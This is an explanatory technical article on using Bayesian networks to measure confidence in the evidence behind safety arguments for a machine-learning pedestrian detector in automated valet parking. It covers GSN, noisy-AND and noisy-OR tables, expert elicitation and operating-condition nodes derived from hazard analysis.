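# Bayesian networks for measuring confidence in the evidence behind machine-learning safety arguments

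## Safety arguments, machine-learning evidence and Bayesian networks

A safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case, is a structured set of claims and evidence meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim about the system into narrower ones and supports those with evidence such as test results or a report on a dataset. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written such arguments, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice is now moving into artificial intelligence.

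Safety evidence is harder to judge when part of the system is a machine-learning component, because its behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by an engineer. One approach is to calculate confidence in the evidence as a probability, using a Bayesian network, which is a graph of uncertain variables where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for the object detector of a self-parking car.

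### The parking system and its argument

In automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car in a handover area and the car drives itself to a free space. A planning component computes a path, and a path follower keeps the car on it. An emergency brake activates whenever the object detector, a neural network that processes sensor data, reports an obstacle within a critical distance. The main safety requirement is that the car shall not collide with a pedestrian unless its own speed is zero. Because the brake relies on the detector's reports, it does not respond to a pedestrian the detector misses.

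In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) set out an argument for this system in a form of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety arguments. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the shapes. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which in GSN means a reference to an item of evidence. Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it and may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Other shapes record the context of a claim and the assumptions behind it.

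Sorokin and colleagues' argument has three levels. The top-level claim is that the parking system meets its pedestrian requirement. This claim is supported by goals about the validity of the requirements, the safety of each component and the safety of the assembled system. The component goal divides into separate goals for detection, planning and control, and the detection goal divides further into data, model, verification and assurance during operation. The pattern contains only goals and strategies, so it does not include the evidence.

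Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance develop the detector's branch down to solutions and focus on three, Sn8.1, Sn9.1 and Sn11.1. They then discuss data, model and tests in that order, which suggests that each solution corresponds to one of these topics. On this reading, Sn8.1 is the evidence that the data are appropriate, with correct labels, enough samples and good coverage of the situations the car will encounter. Sn9.1 is the evidence that the network's design is correct and robust, and Sn11.1 is the evidence that the finished detector behaves as intended under test.

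In GSN, an arrow between a goal and a solution means that the evidence named in the solution is enough to establish the claim in the goal. The solution alone cannot be true or false, because the GSN standard requires it to be a noun phrase, such as "Fault Tree for Hazard H1". The standard also states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. Confidence in a solution is therefore a degree of belief that the evidence is good enough for the claim above it, and the Bayesian networks have to measure that belief.

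### Why the evidence leaves doubt

For conventional braking software, an engineer can write down what the program should do for each kind of input and check the program against that description. Nobody can do the same for software that recognises pedestrians in images. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues pointed out that machine learning is attractive precisely because the training process infers the function from examples, so nobody has to specify it. The assessor, however, then has no such description to check the system against. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon in an image made of pixel values, which means that no rule about individual pixels captures it.

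Ideally, the trained model would give the specified output for every possible input. An assessor cannot check this without a full specification, so Burton and colleagues use a contract instead. It lists assumptions about the operating environment (for example, that street furniture or a pushchair may partly hide a pedestrian) and guarantees that the detector must meet when the assumptions hold (for example, that it finds pedestrians of a given size with a given share of the body hidden). The performance claim is then that, across inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the probability that the detector meets its guarantees exceeds a target.

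Nobody can measure that chance over all possible inputs. Developers measure something on a sample, such as the share of tests passed, and compare it with a threshold. Everything then hangs on one inference:

measurement on the sample > threshold ⇒ chance of meeting the guarantees > target

A confidence network calculates the probability that a claim about a system is true, which is easy to confuse with a probability stated in the claim itself. Suppose a team is 0.9 confident that its detector finds at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians. The 99 in 100 describes the detector's performance, and the 0.9 describes what the team knows about it, so more or better evidence can raise the 0.9 without any change to the detector.

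The inference can fail at each of the three solutions, for different reasons. Even a large dataset may contain few dangerous situations, because they are rare or too risky to stage, and the places where the car operates may come to differ from those in the dataset. The network itself may react to irrelevant features, so that a barely visible change to an image can produce a completely different classification with high reported certainty. The test set probably shares many of the training set's biases, and the lenses, image filters and buffers in the real car may differ from those in the laboratory, so passing the tests may not show that the detector works in the car.

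Burton and colleagues ran a small experiment on how much information a pass rate can leave out. They trained SqueezeNet, a compact image network, on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes with pedestrians, and looked for feature maps (internal channels of the network) that respond to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich and compared the activations. In the ten maps they report, activation for the lower body fell from 80–86 per cent on the normal images to 5–25 per cent on the masked ones.

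They had chosen those maps because the maps respond to legs, so some fall was to be expected, and the experiment did not measure how many people the detector missed. It does show that the network had learned features tied to one part of the body, which a count of missed and false detections would not have revealed. This is especially concerning for valet parking because parked cars often hide people's legs, and one of the hazards that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance analyse is a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object.

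### A separate place for confidence

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and two co-authors, 2011) criticized safety engineers' tendency to combine the argument that a system is safe with the argument that the evidence for its safety can be trusted. The result was often long and rambling, with gaps that reviewers could easily overlook. The paper proposed separating the two. The safety argument deals only with hazards and how the design controls them, while a separate confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument and addresses doubts about the evidence.

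Assurance claim points connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. Each is a small black rectangle on a link in the GSN diagram, marking an assertion that needs its own justification. The link may run from a claim to its sub-claims, its context or a solution. For a solution, the confidence argument must show that the evidence is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and appropriate to the claim. A report on detector tests is trustworthy only if, for example, the testers ran the right version of the network and the results weren't corrupted between collection and analysis. It is appropriate if the tests, assuming they were perfectly executed, are relevant to pedestrians in this kind of car park. Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue than appropriateness, but the doubts specific to machine learning are mostly about appropriateness.

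At each claim point, a sceptical reader should find grounds for believing the assertion, a list of the remaining gaps in knowledge, and reasons why those gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. It can also show where contrary evidence might lie. For example, if nobody has tested the detector at dusk, it might fail then. The engineers can respond by gathering more evidence, changing the design or restricting the conditions of use, for instance to daylight. Burton and colleagues later placed claim points in an argument for a learned model, with separate ones for the training process, the training data, the test data and the performance results.

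Formal guidance has moved in the same direction. The 2021 version of the GSN standard added claim points to the notation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is one of the standards that treat structured assurance cases as a core concept, according to Adler (2020) of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also covers assurance arguments.

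None of this quantifies confidence yet. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can be quantified as the probability that a claim is true, but they hold that reasoning in words about the sources of doubt has to come first, and they leave quantification to those who expect to benefit from it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do expect a benefit, and they attach a Bayesian network at the claim points for their three solutions.

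### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of conditional probability tables. The graph's nodes are variables, such as whether the dataset is complete (yes or no), and its arrows show which variables depend directly on which. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. As in GSN, the arrows may not form loops. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has a starting probability, or prior.

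Together these fix the probability of every combination of states, which mathematicians call the joint distribution. Where Pa(xᵢ) stands for the parents of xᵢ,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | Pa(x₁)) × P(x₂ | Pa(x₂)) × … × P(xₙ | Pa(xₙ))

A simple network might have three yes-or-no variables: D, the training data are complete; M, the model is robust; and T, the detector passes its tests. With one arrow from D to M and another from M to T, the joint probability is P(D, M, T) = P(D) × P(M | D) × P(T | M). This network needs five independent numbers, while a full list of the eight combinations would need seven. The difference grows quickly as variables are added. Ten such variables with at most two parents each need at most 40 numbers instead of 1,023, which matters a good deal when experts have to supply them one by one.

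The network needs fewer probabilities because some arrows are left out. Leaving out an arrow from D to T assumes that, once the model's robustness is known, the completeness of the training data provides no further information about the test result. That assumption is false if the developers drew training and test images from the same flawed collection, and the error will not show up in the calculation.

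Once someone observes part of the network, Bayes' theorem updates the rest. For a variable of interest q and observations e,

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

The result is the posterior, the probability of q given the observations. In the parking system, the observations can include driving conditions such as rain, so the posterior can change while the car is moving.

A network of two nodes is enough to see the mechanism. Let the parent be the claim "the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough" and the child be the outcome of a test campaign. Before the tests, the engineers believe the claim with probability 0.7. They also estimate how the campaign would turn out in either case, and these estimates are the child's conditional probability table (the values are invented):

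| | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Claim false | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The probability that the claim is true and the detector passes the tests is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The probability that the claim is false and the detector still passes is 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. The total probability of a pass is therefore 0.725. Because the detector passed, the probability of the claim rises from 0.7 to a posterior of 0.665 / 0.725, or about 0.92. Had it failed, the posterior would have been 0.035 / 0.275, or about 0.13. A failure changes the probability much more than a pass does, because a good detector would hardly ever fail these tests, while a bad one would sometimes pass them.

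The most doubtful figure is 0.20, the probability that an inadequate detector passes the tests. It depends on how well the tests expose faults, which Burton and colleagues found hard to establish for a fixed test set. If the figure is 0.5 instead, the posterior after a pass drops to about 0.82. If it is 0.95, good and bad detectors pass equally often, so the engineers learn nothing from a pass and the posterior stays at 0.7. Bayes' theorem is sound, but its result is only as reliable as the numbers put into it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* raises this objection against quantitative confidence methods in general, including Bayesian ones, because they need reliable values for the elements of the argument, and those values are themselves uncertain and partly a matter of judgement.

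## Turning an argument into a network and filling its tables

A safety argument in GSN is already a graph without loops, so it converts into a Bayesian network quite easily. Each goal and solution becomes a node, and the arrows reverse to run from evidence to claims, which makes a claim's supports its parents in the network. Filling the probability tables is harder, because somebody has to decide what each number is a probability of and then supply the numbers.

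A single confidence figure can hide two judgements, one about whether the evidence is sound and the other about how strongly it supports the claim, as Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna show in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2025). In their example, test results and a formal proof both support the claim that a complex algorithm is correct. The team is 90 per cent confident that the testers ran and recorded the tests properly, but rates the tests' support for the claim at only 17 per cent, because no finite set of tests is likely to cover everything the algorithm can do. Confidence in the proof is 50 per cent because no expert has checked it yet, but if it is correct, it fully supports the claim even without other evidence.

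The quality of the evidence and the strength of its support correspond roughly to what Hawkins and colleagues call trustworthiness and appropriateness. From these, the network calculates a third quantity, the probability that the claim is true. In the parking system, an unexplained 0.9 for the pedestrian tests could mean that the test records are very probably accurate, or that a detector that passes these tests is very probably good enough. Checking the logs again might raise confidence in the records, but it would not make the tests more relevant.

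The direction of the arrows also affects what an expert has to estimate. In the earlier two-node example, the arrow ran from the claim to the test outcome, so the table held the chances of a pass if the claim was true and if it was false. When the arrow runs from evidence to claim, the table holds the belief in the claim after a pass. To give that figure, the expert still has to consider how often a bad detector would pass, but no longer states that estimate separately.

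### Belief that a claim is true

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, objected that earlier methods never defined what it means for a claim to be true or to follow from other claims, so two experts could both enter 0.9 and mean different things. Their definition comes from model theory, the branch of logic that studies which statements hold in a given structure. A "model" here is not a trained neural network but a description of the system and its surroundings that is complete enough to determine whether each claim is true.

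For some claims, engineers have such a description. They can look through the hazard log and see whether every hazard has a safety goal. For a claim about how software handles all inputs from its environment, the description would have to contain all those inputs, which nobody can write down. The model is therefore partly unknown, and belief in a claim q is the probability that it satisfies q, given what engineers do know about it:

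belief in q = P(M satisfies q | M satisfies A and E)

M is the model, E is the evidence, and A is a set of axioms, meaning the definitions and accepted rules that GSN records as context, assumptions and justifications.

To calculate this belief, Nešić and colleagues look at the premises p₁ to pₙ that support the claim and the inference rule r that connects them to it, which in GSN is the strategy. The claim might be true because the rule and all the premises hold. It might also be true by luck although one of them fails. A full calculation adds up all these cases, but nobody can say with much reliability how probable a claim is once its reasons have collapsed. The method therefore keeps only the case in which everything holds. If the argument fits its inference rule and the premises are independent given the evidence, this leaves

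P(q | A, E) ≥ P(r | A) × P(p₁ | A, E) × … × P(pₙ | A, E)

The result is a lower limit on the belief. Most of the tables also become trivial, because a claim has probability 1 in the row where the rule and every premise hold, and 0 in every other row.

Nešić and colleagues treat the evidence itself as fact and apply judgement to the inference rules instead. They put doubts about the testing tools or the competence of staff into separate claims. A rule gets a belief of 1 if there is a proof that it follows from the axioms, or if it comes from a standard and the argument sets out to show compliance with that standard. The second case is reasonable for compliance but gives little reason to think the standard is right. The remaining rules lead from a type of evidence to a type of claim, for example from passed tests to correct software. GSN has no strategy node between a solution and its goal,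 so Nešić and colleagues add a node for this step.

Their worked example has two hazards. They assign 0.9 to the step from a review to its claim, 0.95 to testing, 0.99 to formal verification, and 0.99 to each of four claims about tools and staff. The product of these values is 0.81. They chose the inputs to land near a result from earlier work, so this figure is not evidence for the method. The effect of adding 18 more hazards is more informative. Belief that the system is acceptably safe drops to 0.56, a loss of about 2 per cent for each added hazard, even though the evidence for each one is as good as before.

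Nešić and colleagues consider this realistic, since twenty uncertain mitigations offer more chances of failure than two. They also accept that no fixed pass mark will suit every system, because a complex system will score lower than a simple one. The rule works well for hazards, all of which need mitigating, but it doesn't allow for redundant premises. If a claim could still hold without a premise, they regard that premise as unnecessary and its inclusion as a fallacy, but engineers often want two independent reasons for believing the same thing.

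### Confidence in levels

Older networks dealt with quality more than truth. *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* (Delic and Mazzanti, 1995) expressed a software safety case as a belief network, another name for a Bayesian network. In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1997) built a network with people who assess safety-critical software for nuclear authorities. Such software includes systems that shut down a reactor when it leaves its safe limits.

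The final node in their network is the adequacy of the computer system specification, an early document that divides the safety functions between hardware and software. An assessor judges it from many kinds of evidence, including the reputation of the companies involved and the commercial pressure on them. Fenton and colleagues first defined the variables, then drew the dependencies between them, and finally built the tables. An assessor who joins a project late can enter what the documents show and leave other nodes unobserved, while one who watched the design develop can enter more. The network covers only one early stage of development, and its builders expected that a complete and trustworthy version would be a very large task.

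In 2011 Denney, Pai and Habli, in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, tried a more compact way to fill the tables. Their example is an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the claim is that its autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The autopilot needs correct readings from an air-pressure sensor (a Pitot probe), a correct specification of the calculation, and code that implements the specification. They found five sources of uncertainty:

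- The probe may fail or supply wrong values.
- The specification may contain the wrong formula or an inaccurate calibration constant.
- The proof that the code matches the specification may be flawed.
- The sub-claims, even if true, may not be enough to establish the main claim.
- The context in which the argument places a claim may be inappropriate.

Every node in the network has five states, from very low to very high confidence. Each state covers a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1, so "very high" runs from 0.8 to 1. Modellers call nodes with ordered states "ranked nodes". The shared scale lets Denney and colleagues combine a confidence level from wind-tunnel statistics with a reviewer's opinion of a formula.

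Denney and colleagues use a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, which lets an engineer enter two numbers for each source instead of five probabilities. The mean is the confidence in the evidence, and the variance reflects how firm that confidence is. Denney and colleagues chose a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.05 for both the probe's calibration and the proof.

These settings give less confidence than they appear to. With a variance of 0.05, about a third of the curve lies above 1, where the truncation removes it. The remaining curve gives probabilities of about 51 per cent for very high confidence, 35 per cent for high, 11 per cent for medium and 2 per cent for the two lowest states together. Its mean is about 0.78, well below the 0.9 that the engineer entered. A smaller variance would bring the two closer.

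For a node with parents, the mean is a weighted average of the parents' values. Confidence that the computation is correct depends on confidence in the proof, Cₚ, and in the specification, Cₛ, each with a weight of 100:

mean = (100 × Cₚ + 100 × Cₛ) / 200

The variance is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, here 1/200, or 0.005. The weights therefore control the spread as well as the balance between parents. Weights of 1 and 1 would give the same average but a variance of 0.5. The curve would then be almost flat, so the parents would hardly influence the result.

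Some such shortcut is unavoidable. A node with three five-state parents has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rows in its table, and each row needs five probabilities. Since each row adds up to 1, an expert would have to supply four numbers per row, or 500 in total, many of them for combinations that nobody has seen. The weighted average fills the whole table from three weights. Intermediate nodes also reduce the number of rows. Five such parents feeding directly into one claim would need 3,125 rows, but grouping them under two intermediate nodes, one with three parents and one with two, cuts the total to 175.

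Averaging lets good evidence make up for bad evidence where it shouldn't. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, rebuilt the aircraft network and changed the input so that the probe failed more often than the argument allowed. Confidence in the main claim fell only from high to medium. The autopilot can't calculate the angle without the probe, so confidence should have fallen further, however carefully the code was written. Different weights would change the size of the drop, but any average has the same weakness.

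Denney and colleagues also warn that "evidence" has different meanings in a safety argument and in a network. The proof is evidence about the code in the argument, while evidence in the network is an observation that changes a node, such as an independent check that makes the proof more credible. In the parking system, the report on the pedestrian tests is evidence in the argument. If an audit finds that the testers used the wrong version of the detector, that finding is evidence to enter in the network. Entering "very high" merely because the report exists would assume what the network is meant to assess.

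### Noisy-AND and noisy-OR

Hobbs and Lloyd (2012), in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation*, returned to true-or-false nodes and offered two ways to combine them. Noisy-AND suits a claim that needs all its supports, such as identifying every hazard and mitigating each one. Noisy-OR suits a claim with several independent supports, any of which could be enough. According to BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company prepared a GSN argument because external auditors expected one, and a Bayesian network of this general kind to convince its own safety engineers.

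Each support has a probability x of being true and a link weight v between 0 and 1. In a noisy-AND, the weight is the share of belief in the claim that disappears if that support alone is false. In a noisy-OR, it is the belief that the support would create if it alone were true. A further number, the leakage k, stands for whatever the listed supports leave out. For a noisy-AND, it is the chance that the claim is false even though all the supports are true. For a noisy-OR, it is the chance that the claim is true even though all of them are false. With independent supports, the formulas are

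noisy-AND: P(claim) = (1 − k) × [1 − (1 − x₁)v₁] × … × [1 − (1 − xₙ)vₙ]

noisy-OR: P(claim) = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × … × (1 − xₙvₙ)

If every weight is 1 and the leakage is 0, they become ordinary AND and OR, the same tables that a fault-tree gate produces.

Suppose the claim is that the pedestrian detector is good enough, and that it rests on adequate data, with probability 0.9, and a robust network, with probability 0.8. The engineers give the data a weight of 0.8 and the network's robustness a weight of 0.5, and they set the leakage at 0.05 for anything they have overlooked (all these values are invented). A noisy-AND produces this table:

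| Data adequate | Network robust | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 |
| No | Yes | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 |
| No | No | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.095 |

Weighting each row by its own probability and adding them up gives the same result as the formula:

0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

Using three numbers to fill a table of four rows saves little, but with ten supports, eleven numbers would fill a table of 1,024 rows.

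The choice of combining rule matters at least as much as the numbers. Here are each rule's results for these two supports, before and after someone discovers that the data are inadequate. The lower limit uses a belief of 0.95 in the inference rule, and the average weights both supports equally. Because the average combines confidence levels, its result is strictly a level of confidence, not the probability that a claim is true.

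| Rule | Data 0.9, network 0.8 | Data 0, network 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.68 | 0 |
| Noisy-AND | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Weighted average | 0.85 | 0.40 |

When the evidence is good, the rules' results differ by less than 0.2. When the evidence about the data turns unfavourable, they range from complete rejection to nearly even odds. An engineer who tests a network only on favourable evidence could easily miss this. For a pedestrian detector, a noisy-OR between data and robustness would be a mistake, because robustness does not make up for training on the wrong data.

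Noisy-OR fits the algorithm with its tests and its unchecked proof. With no leakage, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1), or about 0.58. Complete certainty about the test records would raise this only to 0.585. If an expert checked the proof and confidence in it rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the result would be about 0.92. Hobbs and colleagues also conclude that the team should spend its time on the proof.

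### Getting the numbers from experts

Some inputs come from measurement, such as the statistical confidence level of a wind-tunnel experiment or the failure rate on a sensor's datasheet. Nešić and colleagues suggest taking the strength of reviews and tests from published studies of how many faults these methods find. But those studies mostly concern conventional software, and developers can't infer how well a set of street images exposes a pedestrian detector's faults from how well code review finds programming errors. The developers of a learned component will therefore have to rely more on judgement than the builders of an autopilot.

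Link weights and leakage are even harder to estimate, and Graydon and Holloway point out that Hobbs and Lloyd gave analysts no method for obtaining them. The definitions do suggest what to ask, though. For a weight in a noisy-AND, an expert can imagine learning that the data are inadequate but everything else is fine, then say how much of their belief in the detector would remain. If a fifth would remain, the weight is 0.8. For leakage, an expert has to estimate what the whole team has failed to think of, and it is difficult to see how anyone could check the answer.

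Hobbs and colleagues concede that even careful elicitation may give inaccurate values. They also object to the false precision of software that takes estimates of "about 80%" and "about 70%" and returns a mean of 73.3662625 per cent. They therefore treat the inputs as starting points and use a form of sensitivity analysis, looking at how the result changes in proportion when an input changes. In the noisy-AND example, certainty about the data would raise the result from 0.79 to about 0.86, while certainty about the network's robustness would raise it to about 0.87. Work on robustness is slightly more useful, even though the data have the larger weight, because robustness is more uncertain to begin with.

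Rankings like this can stay the same despite a good deal of error in the inputs, so they are a safer use of the method than the absolute figure. However, a weight of 0.3 on robustness instead of 0.5 would put the data ahead. Hobbs and Lloyd expected that the first result would often be lower than the analyst wanted, and recommended a sensitivity calculation to find the most worthwhile improvement. A team could also use that calculation to find which weight to adjust to get the answer it wants, which is a good reason to write down the weights and their justification before running the network.

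### How much work it takes

Safety engineers already complain about the effort that confidence methods add. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (June 2026), Diemert and Weber estimated this effort by counting the decisions a user must make. They compared Hobbs and Lloyd's method with their own, Certus, and with one that uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that can leave some belief uncommitted. Certus users choose among nine named levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and write short rules for combining them.

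Diemert and Weber took the size of a typical argument from six published cases and modelled it as a regular tree with 226 claims and 132 items of evidence, about 357 nodes after rounding. In Hobbs and Lloyd's method, each item of evidence needs one decision. Each claim needs a weight for every support, a leakage value and a choice between noisy-AND and noisy-OR. In the worst case, the user decides all of this by hand. In the average case, the user sets everything by hand for one claim in five, and software fills in the weights and leakage values for the rest.

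| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Lloyd | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

The worst case for Certus is high because a user could write a separate rule for every combination of the nine levels. Diemert and Weber list it at 270 hours, although their assumption of half a minute per rule decision gives only about 94 hours.

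The hours depend mostly on one other assumption, that judging an item of evidence takes five minutes. For Hobbs and Lloyd's method, judging 132 items takes 11 of the 14 hours, and the weights and combining rules take about three. Diemert and Weber chose these times by intuition and describe the results as rough illustrations. If each item took half an hour, the total would be about 69 hours. The gap between Dempster-Shafer and the other two methods is also partly an effect of the model, which allows five minutes for each of the two judgements Dempster-Shafer needs per item, although a user would presumably read the evidence only once.

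The default weights that save effort in the average case can also understate the effect of a failure. For a noisy-AND, the software divides the weight equally by default, so each of n supports gets 1/n. If a claim rests on the mitigation of ten hazards and one mitigation fails completely, the default reduces belief in the claim by only a tenth. A careful engineer would set those weights close to 1 by hand, which moves the effort back towards the worst case.

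A general method expects the user to enter their confidence in the evidence as a single number at the bottom of the argument. Five minutes may be enough to do this when the user only has to confirm that someone approved a document, but it is hardly enough to decide whether a dataset covers the pedestrians in a car park. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance put their networks at this point instead, and calculate the confidence in each of their three solutions from more specific facts about the data, the model and the tests.

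## Operating-condition nodes derived from hazard analysis

A pedestrian detector that works well on a dry afternoon may miss people in fog, so confidence in the evidence behind it depends partly on where and when the car drives. The conditions a system is designed to handle, such as weather, light, road type and speed, make up its operational design domain (ODD). Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance analyse what could go wrong in the car park to find the conditions that matter to the detector, then use that analysis to build the environmental part of their network.

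### From abilities to measurable conditions

The derivation begins with an ability graph, a diagram of what the system must be able to do and what each ability depends on. Arrows lead from high-level abilities, such as planning a path, down to the abilities they need, and each arrow carries quality requirements, for example on timing or sensor precision. Broad classes of operating condition are at the bottom of the graph. In the parking system's graph, "detect obstacle" depends on traffic infrastructure, weather, sun angle and illumination.

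"Weather" is too broad to measure, so the next step is a hazard analysis. For the hazard that the car fails to detect an object adequately, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list the events that lead up to it and those that follow, with the conditions that affect each one:

| Event | Before or after the hazard | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An object is present | Before | Open or closed car park; driver or pedestrian |
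| The detector has to detect it | Before | Rain, fog, snow; vehicle and surrounding light; sun angle; car's speed; road curvature |
| The car brakes | After | Wet, snowy or sandy surface; car's speed |
| The car hits something ahead | After | Driver or pedestrian; car's speed |

A fault tree then connects the events. This diagram traces an unwanted event back to its causes through AND gates, where all the causes must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. The procedure is to look up the causes of each event, join them with a gate and repeat until reaching atomic events, which are not broken down further. The atomic events supply the measurable conditions. The paper gives no rule for choosing between AND and OR, so an engineer has to decide.

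### Setting and refining the limits

Each condition needs a unit and a range. Rain counts as moderate from 0.25 cm per hour and as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour. Fog has five grades, ranging from visibility of at least 1,610 m to visibility of less than 60 m. These bands follow a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, and some of them suit a car park badly. For example, "low speed" covers everything below 31 km/h, so a self-parking car would probably spend its whole journey in that band.

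Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore refine the limits with simulation traces (records of simulated drives). A decision tree learned from these traces separates conditions inside the ODD from those outside it through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one quantity. For example, under certain light and visibility conditions, speeds up to 43.79 km/h are inside the ODD and higher speeds are outside it.

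The learned rules need checking before anyone relies on them. At 60 km/h in light rain, one printed rule rejects the conditions, while another rule for the same light and visibility accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is no more than 1.84 cm of rain per hour. A single decision tree cannot produce both results. Two further rules cover the same speeds in heavier rain. If "fog" means visibility in metres, as it does in the list of limits, these rules accept visibility up to about 2,615 m and reject anything clearer, which is the opposite of what an engineer would expect.

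Decision trees also split each quantity at fixed values, whereas real limits often depend on combinations, such as speed together with visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider such interactions almost impossible to define beforehand for something as complex as weather, so they build the ODD from recorded operating points. Each recorded point xᵢ gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between them grows. The scores combine into a total α(x) as in a noisy-OR, so one nearby recorded point is enough for a high total.

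A condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a set threshold. If a point known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the recorded points that contribute most to its score. The result follows curved boundaries and does not depend on the order of the data. However, α measures how closely a condition resembles the accepted ones, not the probability that the detector works there, so it could not be used directly in a confidence network.

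Engineers must also decide how finely to divide each condition. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. The second-densest fog grade covers visibility from 60 to 244 m, so it would fail this criterion if a detector worked at 240 m but not at 70 m. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends modelling as finely as possible.

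### From fault tree to network

Each event in the tree becomes a node, and each causal link becomes an arrow from cause to effect. The hazard becomes the output node. Each gate becomes a conditional probability table, which experts fill in and simulation data can later correct. For an AND gate, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance multiply the input probabilities to get the output probability. For an OR gate, the output probability is the probability that at least one input event occurs.

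The network they derive this way carries the label ODD_Suff, short for ODD sufficiency, which the paper never defines. The name suggests the probability that current conditions are good enough for the detector to do its job. That runs in the opposite direction from a hazard, because fog should raise the probability of the hazard and lower the sufficiency. One way to reconcile the two is to read sufficiency as the absence of a hazard caused by the operating conditions:

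P(ODD sufficient | conditions) = 1 − P(hazard | conditions)

A team that copied the hazard's probability into the sufficiency node without this reversal would see confidence rise as the weather got worse.

The choice of hazard also affects which operating conditions the fault tree includes. The worked tree concerns a collision with injury, which depends on braking as well as detection. A slippery surface lengthens the braking distance but has little effect on how visible a pedestrian is. If the sufficiency node included slippery surfaces, sand on the ground would reduce confidence in the detector's dataset, because the data node takes ODD sufficiency as an input. A sufficiency node used to measure confidence in the detector should include only the conditions that affect detection.

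### When one condition causes several failures

Multiplying the inputs of an AND gate is correct only if they are independent. Suppose the car overlooks a pedestrian only when both its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, miss the person. Fog is present with probability 0.2. In fog, the camera misses the pedestrian with probability 0.4 and the lidar with probability 0.3. Without fog, the figures are 0.02 and 0.01 (all these values are invented). Across all weather, each sensor's probability of a miss is

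camera: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.096

lidar: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068

The product of these is about 0.0065. If the sensors fail independently once the weather is known, the true probability that both miss is

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.024

Multiplying the two miss probabilities underestimates the chance that both sensors miss by a factor of 3.7. A camera miss is evidence of fog, so it raises the probability of a lidar miss from 0.068 to about 0.25. For an OR gate, assuming independence overestimates the probability of at least one miss, giving 0.157 instead of 0.140. The independence assumption is therefore most dangerous where designers rely on one sensor to cover for another.

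Adding a fog node with arrows to both sensor nodes corrects the calculation. The AND gate keeps its ordinary table of ones and zeros. The network multiplies the two sensor nodes' probabilities separately for fog and for clear air, weights each product by the probability of that weather, and adds the results to get 0.024. If the car's sensors detect fog during a drive, the result becomes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

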